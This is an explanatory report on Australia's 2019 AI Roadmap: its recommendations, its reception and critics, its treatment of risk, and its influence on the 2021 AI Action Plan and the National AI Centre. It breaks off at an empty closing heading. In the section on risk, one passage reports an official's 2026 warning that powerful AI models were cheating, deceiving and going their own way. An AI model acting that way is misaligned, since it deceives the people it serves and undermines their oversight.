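# Australia's 2019 AI Roadmap: how it was received, what policy it shaped and how its forecasts have held up

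## What was the 2019 roadmap and what did it recommend?

Australia's AI roadmap is a report by Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), *Artificial intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*, which the Australian Government published in November 2019. Six of its twelve authors worked at Data61, the data and digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Five came from the economics consultancy AlphaBeta and one from the Queensland Government. In about fifty pages, the report argues that AI could lift Australia's slow productivity growth, proposes three areas in which the country could specialise, and names seven foundations it would need. Sums here are in Australian dollars.

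### Origins and authorship

The roadmap began with the federal Budget of May 2018, in which the Government set aside $29.9 million over four years for AI. Computerworld (2018) reported that the Government wanted a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national ethics framework to "help identify opportunities in AI and machine learning for Australia" and support responsible development. Data61 took on the technology roadmap and wrote the ethics discussion paper, which came out in April 2019. Standards Australia, the country's main non-government standards body, wrote the standards roadmap, for which the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Explanatory Statement* (2018) records $0.1 million in funding.

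Most of the money was for research projects, and very little was for documents. According to Information Age's *Budget 2018 AI boost with an ethical focus* (2018), the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science received $26 million, CSIRO $2.3 million and the education department $1.5 million. The industry department earmarked $25.0 million for the Cooperative Research Centres Program, which pays for joint projects between companies and researchers. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020) records that the program went on to back 14 AI projects, including drones that map underground mines and a digital stethoscope. The budget tables don't list the roadmap separately, but its cost presumably came out of CSIRO's share.

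Stefan Hajkowicz, the lead author, specialised in strategic foresight, which uses scenarios and long-term trends to help organisations make decisions about an uncertain future. He did not train as a computer scientist. His staff profile, CSIRO's *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz*, lists degrees in cartography and geography, a postgraduate diploma in economics and a career at the agency that began in 1999. By April 2019 he ran Data61's Insight Team and was research leader on both the roadmap and the ethics framework project, according to a conference biography, Creative Innovation's *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz* (2019). His background is relevant to reading the roadmap, which is much closer to a foresight study than to an engineering plan.

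CSIRO describes the industry department as co-developer of the roadmap. Data61 and the department ran consultation workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth that hundreds of people attended, and a steering committee drawn from industry, government and community organisations guided the research. The eight peer reviewers who read early drafts included AI professor Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, Peter Corke of the Queensland University of Technology, and Sue Keay. Five of the eight, including Walsh and Keay, held positions at Data61, so the review was only partly external. Walsh had already told Information Age that the $30 million in the 2018 Budget was useful but that he hoped for "some serious cash in the future", given what China, France and others were spending.

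The authors also surveyed 72 AI start-ups, searched more than four million job advertisements for AI roles, and counted 285 uses of AI in Australia, of which 152 were in companies, 93 in governments and 40 in research organisations.

### The argument

Hajkowicz and colleagues defined AI broadly, as "a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems autonomously" and carry out tasks towards set objectives. Machine learning is central to their account, but they also included robotics, computer vision, language technology, automated planning and the rule-based expert systems that date from the 1960s. Because the definition was so broad, they could cite driverless mining trucks, a retinal implant and a traffic-light system as examples of Australian strength.

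The AI Roadmap described AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that almost every industry can use. It compared AI with electricity, which reshaped existing industries and created a new one that employed hundreds of thousands of Australians. It also reported that Australian productivity, or how efficiently the economy turns inputs into outputs, had grown over the previous ten years at roughly half its 30-year average rate. GDP growth had fallen from 5.6% a year in the 1960s to 2.6% in the 2010s, and the population was ageing. Without faster productivity growth, living standards would not keep improving as they had.

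The AI Roadmap suggested that AI "could be the missing ingredient in the productivity equation", but its chart of growth by decade has question marks instead of figures for an "AI enabled" 2020s. In support, it cited a working paper by academic economists, a report by the consulting firm Accenture, and estimates by McKinsey and AlphaBeta of what digital technology as a whole might add to the economy. McKinsey estimated $140 billion to $250 billion by 2025, including $30 billion to $60 billion from automation.

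The roadmap also argued for specialisation on competitive grounds. Fourteen advanced economies had announced $86 billion of AI programs in a few years, most of it public money. Australia had just budgeted $29.9 million and could hardly match that spending in every area, so the roadmap looked for niches in the world market. When it came out, Hajkowicz told CSIRO (2019) that specialisation was the key to the country's future with AI.

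### Three areas of specialisation

The roadmap used three tests to choose areas: whether Australia already had a comparative advantage, whether AI could solve a large problem at home, and whether Australians could sell the solution abroad.

The roadmap identified cost as the main domestic problem in health, ageing and disability. Australia spent $181 billion on healthcare in 2016–17, a tenth of the economy, and real spending was growing by 4.7% a year, faster than real incomes. The roadmap predicted that AI would bring earlier diagnosis, sensors that let older people stay in their own homes, and better aids for the 4.3 million Australians with a disability. Its examples of local capability included the bionic eye, an implant that restores some sight, and a decision-support system for trauma teams that Deakin University developed with the Alfred Hospital. As evidence of export potential, it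 cited an AlphaBeta estimate that the global market for precision healthcare would be worth $140 billion to $190 billion by 2028.

For cities, towns and infrastructure, the AI Roadmap cited 1,137 road deaths in 2018, congestion costs of $16.5 billion in 2015, and cost overruns on 65% of major road projects. South Korea, Germany and the United States led in making automated cars, so the roadmap suggested that Australia work on the technology that lets vehicles exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. The Adelaide company Cohda Wireless already supplied more than 60% of the world's trials of that technology. Sydney's adaptive traffic-light system, then 40 years old, was running in 27 countries.

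Australia's existing strength is easiest to see in the third area, natural resources and environment. In the Pilbara, a mining region of Western Australia, Fortescue ran 112 driverless trucks and Rio Tinto had 140 automated ones. The Queensland University of Technology had built AgBot II, a weeding robot that it thought could save farmers $1.3 billion a year, and an underwater robot that hunts the starfish destroying coral on the Great Barrier Reef. The problems were an ageing and shrinking farm workforce, drought, herbicide-resistant weeds and declining ore quality. Australian gold ore held about 30 grams per tonne in the late 1800s and about 3 by the 2010s. On exports, the roadmap described growing world demand for food and minerals but gave no market estimate like those for health and cities.

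The roadmap called this "an early and emerging analysis" that later work was expected to refine. It did not show which other areas had been considered, or how any area had scored on the three tests, which is a little surprising because its lead author is known for work on structured decision-making. The areas are also very broad. Together they cover hospitals, aged care, transport, energy, construction, cybersecurity, farming, mining and conservation, so a government could follow the advice and still have to choose most of its priorities.

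### Three strategies for getting there

The AI Roadmap also described specialisation as one of three development strategies. It cited studies of the European Union and of 20 OECD countries that linked technological specialisation with faster growth, and gave the example of Pittsburgh, which turned to steel research after most of its mills closed. It acknowledged that the main danger is backing the wrong technology. As a counterexample, it described the area around Cambridge in England, where more than 1,200 high-tech firms had grown up by 2000 with almost no central direction. The roadmap fairly concluded that planned and unplanned growth can both work, but this makes its advice to specialise less firm than it looks in the executive summary.

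Mission-directed research starts from a national problem and a measurable goal. The British government had set a mission for chronic disease, in which AI and other innovations would help doctors catch 50,000 more cancers early and so prevent 20,000 deaths within five years of diagnosis. The roadmap suggested that Australia might also want a bold target for early cancer diagnosis, but did not propose a number. It said Australia could pursue missions as well as the specialisations.

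An ecosystem strategy maps the organisations that already have relevant expertise and connects them. The idea comes from a 1993 article on Apple by the business writer James Moore, and the Commonwealth Bank had recently reorganised its institutional banking arm along these lines. The roadmap argued that the strategy suited Australia because the country's AI capability was scattered across universities, agencies, companies and cities. Connecting these would reduce the need for new central institutes.

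### Seven foundations

Whichever strategy the country followed, the authors thought it would need to act on seven fronts:

- Specialist workforce. They estimated that Australia had 6,600 AI specialist workers, up from 650 in 2014. Around 500,000 people in information and communications technology (ICT) had suitable skills to build on. The authors also wanted stronger mathematics teaching from kindergarten onwards, because Australian 15-year-olds had been slipping down the international rankings since 2003.
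- Retraining for everybody else. Most workers would never build AI but would see their jobs change. An AlphaBeta study with Google put the extra time they would need for learning new skills at 33% over a lifetime. Short courses known as micro-credentials were one suggested answer.
- Data. Developers needed better access to labelled datasets, and clearer guidance on the acceptable use of private information. When Google's DeepMind worked on detecting kidney injuries with a London hospital, the hard part was protecting 1.6 million patient records, not designing the algorithms.
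- Trust. Users hand over some control and often personal data to a system whose workings they cannot inspect. The authors expected few people to adopt AI unless they trusted both the product and the company behind it.
- Research. Australia spent 1.9% of GDP on research and development of all kinds, against an OECD average of 2.4%.
- Digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. Farm robots are of limited use where there is no reliable connection, and automated systems give attackers more to aim at.
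- Standards, interoperability and ethics. The authors wanted standards for safety, transparency and data quality, among other things, and left the detail on ethics to the ethics discussion paper.

### The headline forecasts

Some of the roadmap's best-known numbers were its own, and others came from AlphaBeta, the accounting firm PwC, Deloitte Access Economics and the World Economic Forum.

| Forecast | Figure | Date | Origin |
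|---|---|---|---|
| Value of digital technologies, including AI, to Australia | $315 billion | 2028 | AlphaBeta with Data61 |
| Value of AI to the world economy | $22.17 trillion | 2030 | PwC |
| AI specialist workers needed in Australia | 32,000 to 161,000 | 2030 | The roadmap's authors |
| Australian ICT workforce | 758,700, up from 663,100 | 2023 | Deloitte Access Economics |
| Jobs worldwide | 75 million displaced, 133 million created | 2022 | World Economic Forum |

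### A set of options

Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, released the roadmap in Canberra on 15 November 2019 at Techtonic, the country's first national AI summit. In her *Opening keynote at Techtonic*, she called it "the Government's AI Roadmap" but described its status modestly, saying that it "informs the Government's approach" and calling its three specialisations "possible". Hajkowicz and colleagues were similarly modest in the roadmap itself, writing that they meant to help guide future investment and start a national dialogue.

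The roadmap has no budget, no timetable and no list of who should do what. A diagram shows Australia's "journey" in four stages, from experiments through new skills and productivity gains to new industries, but the only date attached is 2030. The roadmap says that government, industry and the community "should consider taking action" on the seven foundations. It comes closest to assigning responsibility in a passage on the risks of specialising, where it suggests that the Australian Government "could consider leading the coordination" of a strategy with industry and researchers.

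## How did government, industry and critics respond?

The roadmap had a friendly launch and a few days of trade-press coverage, but drew very little detailed criticism. Much of the criticism now linked to it was about how little the Government was spending on AI or the quality of Data61's ethics discussion paper, and some of it was published before the roadmap came out.

### The launch

More than 100 people from universities and industry attended Techtonic, where Andrews spent much of her speech on public doubts about AI. She said many Australians were "unconvinced" by AI and worried about their jobs, and she wanted to turn that anxiety into excitement. She promised that "AI will mean more jobs, not less", and called AI crucial to the Government's target of 1.25 million new jobs by 2024, but did not estimate how many of those jobs it would provide.

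Hajkowicz was more careful, saying in CSIRO's *AI for health infrastructure and natural resources key to Australia's future prosperity* (2019) that AI would create more jobs than it displaced but that existing workers would need new skills. The roadmap gives little support for either version, since its only overall figure for net job creation is a global forecast from the World Economic Forum.

CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, argued for a narrow focus. He told Riley, in *AI roadmap points to co-creation*, that Australia couldn't compete if it tried to "boil the ocean" and should put more effort into "fewer, bigger things". He conceded that the country had started late, so he wanted early projects to produce visible benefits and new jobs so that the public wouldn't see automation as a job-killer. CSIRO had put $19 million into AI projects as a kick-start, though it had announced that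 money a year earlier.

### The press and industry bodies

Most of the coverage repeated the launch material. Technology Decisions' *Roadmap points Australia to AI specialisation* (2019), for instance, opened with the $22.17 trillion estimate for the world economy and went on to the three specialisations. iTnews' *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea* was drier, remarking that the "visionary roadmap to the future" rested, "handily", on examples already on the market or close to it. The criticism is fair, since the examples include a 40-year-old traffic-light system, but existing strength was one of the roadmap's own criteria for choosing specialisations.

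The Australian Computer Society (ACS), the professional body for the technology industry, published a more substantial article. It described the roadmap as full of "heady projections and aspirational forecasts" and asked whether Australia could deliver on them. It cited a Deloitte survey of executives in which Australia came last for the share of companies seeking a competitive advantage from AI. Half of the Australian companies hoped only to catch up, compared with 21% in China, while 22% wanted to widen a lead or leapfrog their rivals, compared with 55% in China. The survey measured ambition rather than ability, but the results still raised doubts about the roadmap, whose first stage depends on companies choosing to experiment.

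Few industry bodies seem to have commented in public. The Committee for Melbourne, a business network, welcomed the roadmap's "helpful initial guidance and direction" in *A Federal Government Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Data61 sat on the steering committee of the network's AI taskforce, alongside Telstra, the Commonwealth Bank and several consulting firms, so the network's view was not quite an outside one. In March 2020 Standards Australia said that its standards roadmap built on Data61's work. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had set out its position eight months before Data61's roadmap appeared, in *Digital skills shortages and R&D tax incentives remain obstacles to Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

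### Ambition and money

The most persistent complaint was about funding. Clare O'Neil, innovation spokeswoman for the Labor opposition, accused the Government of believing that Australia's share of the AI windfall would "magically appear". In her comments to Riley, she compared the $29.9 million in the 2018 Budget with $2.4 billion over five years in France, $2.7 billion in South Korea and more than $30 billion in China. She also criticised a lackadaisical attitude in government in Computerworld's *Australia risks being 'steamrolled on AI,' Labor's O'Neil says*. Labor had made this complaint since at least 2018, when her colleague Ed Husic argued in InnovationAus' *Labor confronts AI underspending* that "lukewarm interest" from government was making businesses cautious too.

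O'Neil's comparison is rough. The Chinese figure was an amount China was "seeking to invest", and her US$120 billion figure was only a recommendation from Stanford University. She also left out Australia's ordinary research funding. According to Hajkowicz and colleagues, the Australian Research Council had awarded $243 million since 2010 to projects it classed as AI and image processing. That is about $24 million a year, roughly three times the annual value of the Budget measure. South Australia had added $7.1 million for a machine-learning institute and Queensland $3 million for an AI hub. But other countries had ordinary research budgets too, and the gap remains after adjusting for population. South Korea's program came to about $53 per person, compared with $1.20 for Australia's.

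The roadmap compared spending by companies, noting that all Australian businesses together spent $16.7 billion on research and development in 2015–16, while Amazon alone was spending $31 billion a year. It did not compare Australia's budget with other governments' programs. It also did not estimate the cost of its own proposals, so critics could not judge whether $29.9 million was enough for the plan and could only compare it with foreign spending.

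Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, had a deeper objection, to Australia's general position in AI. Williams (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence race*, wrote that Australia "does not yet have an artificial intelligence strategy or roadmap", so her article came before the roadmap. The ACS article quoted her doubts beside the roadmap's forecasts, which makes them look like a response to it. She called Australian AI research "a boutique activity" compared with the leaders, and calculated that the Budget measure came to 30 cents per Australian per year. By the same calculation, Canada's five-year AI strategy cost about 68 Canadian cents per person per year, so Australia was further behind South Korea than behind Canada.

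Williams counted fewer than 30 Australian AI start-ups, against 1,394 in the United States, using figures from the research firm CB Insights. Hajkowicz and colleagues surveyed 72, and cited an industry report in which 21% of 1,465 Australian start-ups, or about 300, considered AI relevant to their products. The disagreement is largely about what counts as an AI company. The roadmap based its specialisations on a claim to "world-leading capabilities", which is harder to sustain outside robotics and mining under a stricter definition. Williams accepted that Australia was quick to adopt technology, but worried that foreign suppliers would get most of the benefit. She wanted the country to aim for global leadership by drawing on its legal system, universities and relatively inclusive society.

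By the end of 2020 the Government had published a discussion paper on its planned AI Action Plan, and critics had turned to the plan's funding. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarised an article on a legal news site in which Lesley Sutton and Luke Standen judged the plan's financial support inadequate. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Stanford survey of AI worldwide, treated the roadmap and the discussion paper as frameworks for developing a national strategy, and listed the same $29.9 million. An article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, blamed the problem on a habit of leaving technology to the market.

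Three of the roadmap's reviewers, Walsh, Keay and the roboticist Michael Milford, later became prominent critics of Australia's spending on AI. In 2023 they were among eleven professors in the Kingston AI Group who asked what Australia could do with $1 billion for AI research. *The $1 billion dollar question* (Batstone, Gould, van den Hengel and colleagues, 2023) compared the roughly $100 million for AI and quantum technology in that year's Australian Budget with the more than $500 million Canada committed in 2021 and the roughly $565 million Singapore spent over five years. The professors wanted research centres attached to leading universities, with budgets fixed for five to ten years.

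The Kingston group criticised governments for accepting the roadmap's ambition without funding it, but did not reject the roadmap itself. The group repeated its $315 billion figure, and their list of areas that public investment could help was the roadmap's three specialisations plus defence. By then Labor was in power and Husic was the industry minister, so the complaint was no longer partisan. The group's members worked in the field that the money would support, so they had an interest in the outcome.

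Walsh made the point again that year in Public Spectrum's *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*. Britain had just added £1 billion to its AI funding, and he had seen no similar ambition from the Australian government. Keay was blunter about the National AI Plan of December 2025, saying in Channel News' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?* that it had "all of the right words" but "zero new dollars of investment", and that nobody had upgraded the country's supercomputing facilities since 2018. The same article reports $29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute, so she was probably referring to funding for research and industry.

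Keay was much more positive about Australian research than Williams had been. She said the country still produced a larger share of the world's AI research than its population would suggest, but risked losing it. Both can be right, because Keay was counting research output and Williams was mostly looking at companies, products and the transfer of knowledge to business.

### Risk in the roadmap

None of these critics examined what the roadmap said about the dangers of AI. The roadmap mostly treats risk as something that might deter customers. The section on trust, for example, warns that developers face a "significant trust hurdle", including "perceived risk", before consumers "use (and buy) their products".

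The main example is the fatal accident involving an automated Uber car in March 2018. Hajkowicz and colleagues cited a survey taken shortly afterwards, in which 64% of American millennials said they would not ride in a self-driving car, up from 49%. They concluded that automated vehicles would not spread until people trusted them, but did not discuss why the car had failed or who should have prevented it. They also drew on a German study of how companies win trust through good interfaces and manuals, scientific reviews, visible trials and a record of success. These methods would help a company with a safe product that people fear, but they are less useful when people trust a product that isn't safe.

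The roadmap hardly discusses loss of control. It notes that using AI involves "the surrender of some level of human control to a machine", but only to explain why the user must trust the machine to do the job as well as a person would. It does not consider a system that pursues an aim nobody intended, or that people cannot correct. Its conclusion mentions that "AI is already coding its own AI" and that the technology has "unknown future possibilities", and gives both as reasons why the world is paying attention. Andrew Charlton, who founded AlphaBeta and is one of the roadmap's named authors, was an assistant minister by July 2026, when he warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", as Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*.

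The AI Roadmap directly addresses deliberate misuse in one sentence, which says that cybercriminals will use AI to create new kinds of vulnerability. A passage on cities mentions attacks on cars, the energy grid and hospitals, but mainly to introduce AI as a way of fighting cybercrime. It also describes generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method for making images that look real to people, as "a major breakthrough", without mentioning that anyone might use them to deceive.

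The roadmap's date does not explain these gaps, because Williams, writing in the same year and also mainly about national competitiveness, gave several pages to risk. The risks she covered included automated spear phishing (in which software writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim), voice imitation, deepfakes, the poisoning of training data, and systems that behave unpredictably because they are badly built. The roadmap could have drawn on the same material, but it omitted these risks or left them to others.

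The roadmap's clearest omission is regulation. It uses the word when describing France's strategy, which included a review of French law, but makes no equivalent suggestion for Australia. It calls for technical standards and guidance on the acceptable use of private data, but does not discuss whether existing law was adequate or which body should enforce it. Yet the Australian Government's launch release, *AI the next frontier to solving national challenges*, lists "regulation" among the areas of focus that the roadmap suggests, and Andrews repeated this in her speech.

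### The ethics discussion paper and its critics

The roadmap left most of these questions to the ethics discussion paper, which Hajkowicz wrote with seven others. That paper drew much harsher criticism than the roadmap did. It proposed eight core principles, including that an AI system should produce a net benefit, do no harm, obey the law and treat people fairly.

Roger Clarke, a consultant and former chair of the Australian Privacy Foundation, criticised it twice. In *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation & Science re 'Artificial Intelligence'* (Clarke, 2019), he argued that the analysis of harms was inadequate and should cover poor data, unsuitable methods of inference, decisions that nobody can explain, machines given too much independence, and supply chains in which no one is responsible. He thought the burden of proof should fall on the people deploying AI, since it might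 do serious harm before anyone understood it. He thought designing the laws was probably a job for the Australian Law Reform Commission, but he expected Data61 to admit that self-regulation would not be enough.

He also compared the paper with 50 principles he had compiled from about 30 earlier documents and found 12 of them in it, a score of 24%. In October 2019, before the roadmap's release, Clarke (2019) raised the score to 26% in *The Current AI Push is Naive, Unethical, or Both* and called the paper "a plea for a law-free zone" resting on unenforceable principles.

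The score has had more attention than it deserves. It measures how many topics a document covers, so a short list will always do badly against a long one compiled from 30 sources. Clarke gave Google 14% and the OECD 40%, and 13 of the 14 government and non-government documents he scored fell between 8% and 34%. Data61's paper was ordinary by comparison. Only the European Commission's guidelines passed, at 74%. Clarke's points about harm and enforcement are stronger and don't depend on the score.

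Clarke was judging the ethics discussion paper, and could not have been judging the roadmap, but one of his objections applies to both. He disliked a definition, which he attributed to Marshall, of AI as algorithms that solve problems "without human guidance", because he thought it essential that in complicated social settings machines assist people rather than replace their judgement. The roadmap's definition uses almost the same words.

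Privacy specialists found more basic faults. In a joint submission published by the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019), Anna Johnston and her co-authors said that the ethics discussion paper misdescribed the Privacy Act and relied far too heavily on consent. Under Australian law, they explained, an organisation that collects personal information for one purpose generally can't use it for another unless an exception applies, and consent is only one of the exceptions. Training data is very often information collected for another purpose, such as treating a patient, and asking everyone in a large dataset for consent is rarely practical. The most likely legal route is a research exception, which can require approval from an ethics committee, a process the discussion paper didn't mention. These faults also affect the roadmap, because its section on data refers readers to the discussion paper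 for the ethical handling of data.

The University of Melbourne's response of June 2019 was friendlier. Its contributors supported the attempt to weigh risks against benefits, and noted that refusing to use automation could be unethical if it would save lives on the roads. But they agreed with Salinger Privacy about privacy law and found other gaps. The paper treated Indigenous Australians mainly as people whom technology would affect, and said too little about them as users and inventors. It discussed discrimination against people with disabilities but neglected accessible design. It also left out robustness. For example, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a machine-learning system misread it. The university proposed a Technology Commissioner within the Australian Human Rights Commission to oversee the area.

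### Were the two papers enough together?

Data61 could reasonably tell anyone who called the roadmap weak on risk that the 2018 Budget had planned a separate document on ethics. Hajkowicz and colleagues wrote that the ethics discussion paper "accompanies this document", and CSIRO described the pair the same way. The Government had also adopted its AI Ethics Principles the week before Techtonic, and Andrews said the roadmap complemented them.

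After the consultation, the Government kept fairness, privacy, transparency, contestability and accountability from the draft principles. It dropped net benefit, doing no harm and legal compliance, and added wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety. The last of these at least mentions robustness, a problem the University of Melbourne had raised. But according to Johnston, who added an angry update to Salinger Privacy's submission, the Government published the new list without explanatory material. She called the principles "motherhood statements" and said that the department had dealt with her group's criticism, and 129 other submissions, by backing away from the hard questions. She was wrong to add that the exercise had used up a big chunk of the $29.9 million, as most of that money went to research projects. Her main complaint is fair, because the roadmap directed readers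 to a long ethics discussion paper that the Government had just replaced with a much shorter list.

Voluntary principles also do nothing about criminals or careless companies that ignore them, though they may guide organisations that want to behave well. The two documents together therefore still left misuse and enforcement largely uncovered. Putting ethics in a separate paper also affected the roadmap's advice. None of its three tests for a specialisation covered how much harm a failure could do, although the areas chosen included hospitals, cars and the electricity grid.

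The legal question Clarke had pressed stayed open for years. In 2023 the Government asked the public whether Australia needed AI-specific rules like those then going through the European Union. By December 2025 it had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing laws. Keay told Channel News that she could accept this if there were a quick way to update those laws as new threats appeared. In 2023 Walsh had thought the biggest risk was missing the economic opportunity, but in a National Press Club address in February 2026 he warned that Australia's approach to regulating AI was inadequate, according to ABC News' *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms* (2026).

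## How much did it shape the AI Action Plan and the National AI Centre?

The roadmap came with no money for its proposals. The May 2021 Budget provided the first large sum, $124.1 million for AI, and a month later the Government published an AI Action Plan explaining how it would spend the money. The roadmap clearly shaped one of the plan's four spending measures and supplied some of the plan's facts. The roadmap's main advice, to concentrate on a few areas, had much less effect, and the evidence that it led to the National AI Centre is weak.

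### The 2020 discussion paper

In late 2020 the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources published a discussion paper asking the public what an AI plan should contain. The paper listed the AI roadmap, the ethics discussion paper and the standards roadmap as three reports that the 2018 Budget had supported to inform policy. The department had co-developed the AI roadmap, so it was partly citing its own work.

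The department repeated the roadmap's full workforce range for 2030. It also set out the three specialisations in a box, arguing that Australia's AI talent was dispersed and that the country should cluster its activity "around our comparative strengths". The roadmap had cited $86 billion in foreign AI programs as a reason to look for niches, but the department used the figure mainly to argue for urgency. It said the money was speeding up the technology and Australia could not risk falling behind as it recovered from COVID-19.

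The department also wrote that it was adopting Data61's description of AI. Its version keeps the idea that Clarke had disliked, of machines working without human guidance, but applies it only "in some cases". That idea is better evidence of Data61's influence than the opening phrase, "a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems", because *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019) had used the same phrase in July 2019, four months before the roadmap came out. That report was written for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which brings together the country's four national academies, and Walsh was one of the roadmap's peer reviewers, so the phrase was probably circulating in a fairly small group. The ACOLA definition goes on to tasks that require thinking when humans do them, while Data61's and the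 department's go on to machines that work autonomously.

The $315 billion estimate is weaker evidence of the roadmap's influence. It appears in both the discussion paper and the plan, but it comes from a 2018 AlphaBeta report for Data61, which the plan cites directly.

The consultation on the roadmap may have mattered as much as its text. The department sorted the opportunities and challenges that it said had emerged from Techtonic, and from consultation on the roadmap and the ethics framework, into four streams (business, research, people and society). The plan's four focus areas (business adoption, talent, national challenges and responsible AI) cover much the same ground.

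By this stage the department had added natural disasters, cyber security and space to the roadmap's three areas as problems that AI might help with.

### What the plan took from the roadmap

*Australia's AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021) cites the roadmap by Hajkowicz and colleagues for the definition of AI, the top of the workforce range, and the argument that AI could lower energy costs, improve health and protect the environment. These citations show that officials used the roadmap as a source, but not that they followed its advice.

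A $33.7 million grants program called AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia is better evidence, because the Government was using the roadmap to decide where money would go. The department wrote that the program's challenges would focus on "areas of AI specialisation identified in the Artificial Intelligence Roadmap". Porter's speech *Techtonic 2.0* (2021) records the same commitment. Christian Porter gave it when he launched the plan at a second national summit, less than three months after replacing Andrews as industry minister.

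Even so, the roadmap was one of four sources from which challenges could be drawn. The others were the National Science and Research Priorities, CSIRO's research missions and the Modern Manufacturing Strategy. The roadmap's areas were already broad, so a government that could choose from all four sources could justify almost any project.

The manufacturing strategy was probably the stronger influence on the plan as a whole. The Government had committed $1.5 billion to it in the 2020–21 Budget, about twelve times what it gave AI the following year. The strategy's six priorities were resources and critical minerals, food and beverages, medical products, recycling and clean energy, defence, and space. The first four overlap at least partly with the roadmap's areas, but defence and space do not. The plan borrows the idea of comparative advantage, the first of the roadmap's three tests, to describe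 where AI graduates should get work experience, but its only examples are the six manufacturing priorities.

The department listed nearly 90 public submissions, several workshops and the 2019 Techtonic summit as sources for the plan, but not the roadmap. The omission suggests that officials did not see the plan as the roadmap's next stage. The roadmap's ideas could still easily have reached the plan through the summit, where it was launched, or through the submissions, which responded to a discussion paper that set out the roadmap's specialisations.

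The AI Action Plan was also broader in ambition than the AI Roadmap. The roadmap started from the problem that a country with a small budget has to choose which industries to focus on, while the plan aimed to make Australia a global leader in developing and adopting AI, without limiting this to particular industries.

### Where the $124.1 million went

The plan had four new budget measures. The rounded amounts add up to $124.2 million.

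| Measure | Funding | Closest theme in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres | $53.8 million | Connecting existing organisations |
| AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia | $33.7 million | Specialisation and national missions |
| Next Generation AI Graduates | $24.7 million | Specialist workforce |
| Catalysing the AI Opportunity in our Regions | $12 million | None |

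The part of the AI Action Plan that most closely matched the roadmap was its national challenges program, AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia. The Government would name a problem, businesses would compete to solve it, and the winners would test their systems with a government agency. The agency could then buy the result, while the company kept the intellectual property and could sell it elsewhere. This fits the roadmap's criteria of a large problem at home and a market abroad. It also resembles the mission strategy, although the plan set no measurable goal.

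The graduates program matched the first of the roadmap's seven foundations. It promised at least 234 scholarships, from honours degrees to doctorates. The federal government would pay about $106,000 for each, and universities and industry would pay a share. That was a useful number of researchers but a very small part of the shortage the plan described, less than 1% of even the roadmap's lowest estimate of 32,000 workers. A separate program, outside the $124.1 million, offered another 234 scholarships in fields such as robotics, cyber security and quantum computing.

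The regional program offered up to 36 grants of $250,000 to $1 million each, but its $12 million budget would have allowed an average of only about $333,000 if the Government had awarded them all. Many of the roadmap's farming and mining examples are in the regions, so some projects would have suited the roadmap. But the program selected projects by location, and its stated purpose was to spread the benefits of AI evenly around the country. The roadmap had argued for nearly the opposite, concentrating effort where Australia was already strong.

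None of the four measures came under the plan's fourth focus area, responsible and inclusive AI. For that area, the department relied on work already under way, including a review of the Privacy Act and a pilot in which six companies, among them Telstra, Microsoft and the Commonwealth Bank, tested the AI Ethics Principles. It also pointed to existing programs for general retraining and data. The specialist workforce was the only one of the roadmap's seven foundations that clearly got a new AI measure of its own.

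Porter's foreword put the Government's direct investment in AI since 2018 at almost half a billion dollars. The plan does not itemise this total, but the amounts it gives for direct AI measures add up to about $417 million. Nearly half of that is Australian Research Council grants, which AI researchers win in open competition with other disciplines, so much of the grant money would presumably have gone to AI without any plan.

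### Did the roadmap lead to the National AI Centre?

Data61 wrote the roadmap and later housed the National AI Centre, so a link between the two is plausible. The centre's design also fits the roadmap's ecosystem strategy of connecting existing bodies in preference to founding new ones. The Government placed the centre inside Data61 instead of founding a separate institute, and gave it the job of coordinating Australia's AI expertise, bringing businesses and researchers together, and keeping the four capability centres working towards the same goals.

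The centre's other main task, helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, does not correspond to any of the seven foundations. It is much closer to the 2020 discussion paper, in which the department described small firms that were only beginning to use digital technology and did not know which AI tools existed. The capability centres, which were for the same firms, were to specialise by type of application, such as robotics or AI-assisted manufacturing. The plan did not tie them to health, cities or natural resources.

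Walsh and colleagues had proposed something more like a national centre before the roadmap came out. They wanted an independently led body, either a new institute or an existing one with a larger remit, to bring together government, universities and business. The Government knew of this proposal, because its National Science and Technology Council and Chief Scientist had commissioned the ACOLA report that contained it. But the proposed body had a broader purpose than the centre the Government set up. It would also oversee how people designed and used AI, and run long projects on human rights, psychology, regulation and industrial relations. The report compared it with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which is a regulator. The Government's centre had a similar coordinating role, but it was not independent of government and had no power of oversight.

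The plan may also have drawn on other sources. By 2020, South Australia, Queensland, Western Australia and Victoria were all supporting AI or data science hubs, so a federal coordinator was a fairly obvious next step. Porter said the 90 or so submissions had informed the plan's measures, but did not say who had suggested what.

The Government launched the centre in December 2021. The Australian Government's *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future* and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched* both present it as part of the AI Action Plan, and neither mentions the roadmap. The roadmap made a good case for a coordinating body, but nobody in government seems to have named it as the reason for creating one. Data61 already had the researchers and industry contacts that a host would need,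 which may have mattered more than anything it had written. The Government also gave CSIRO the graduates program to run.

### After the change of government

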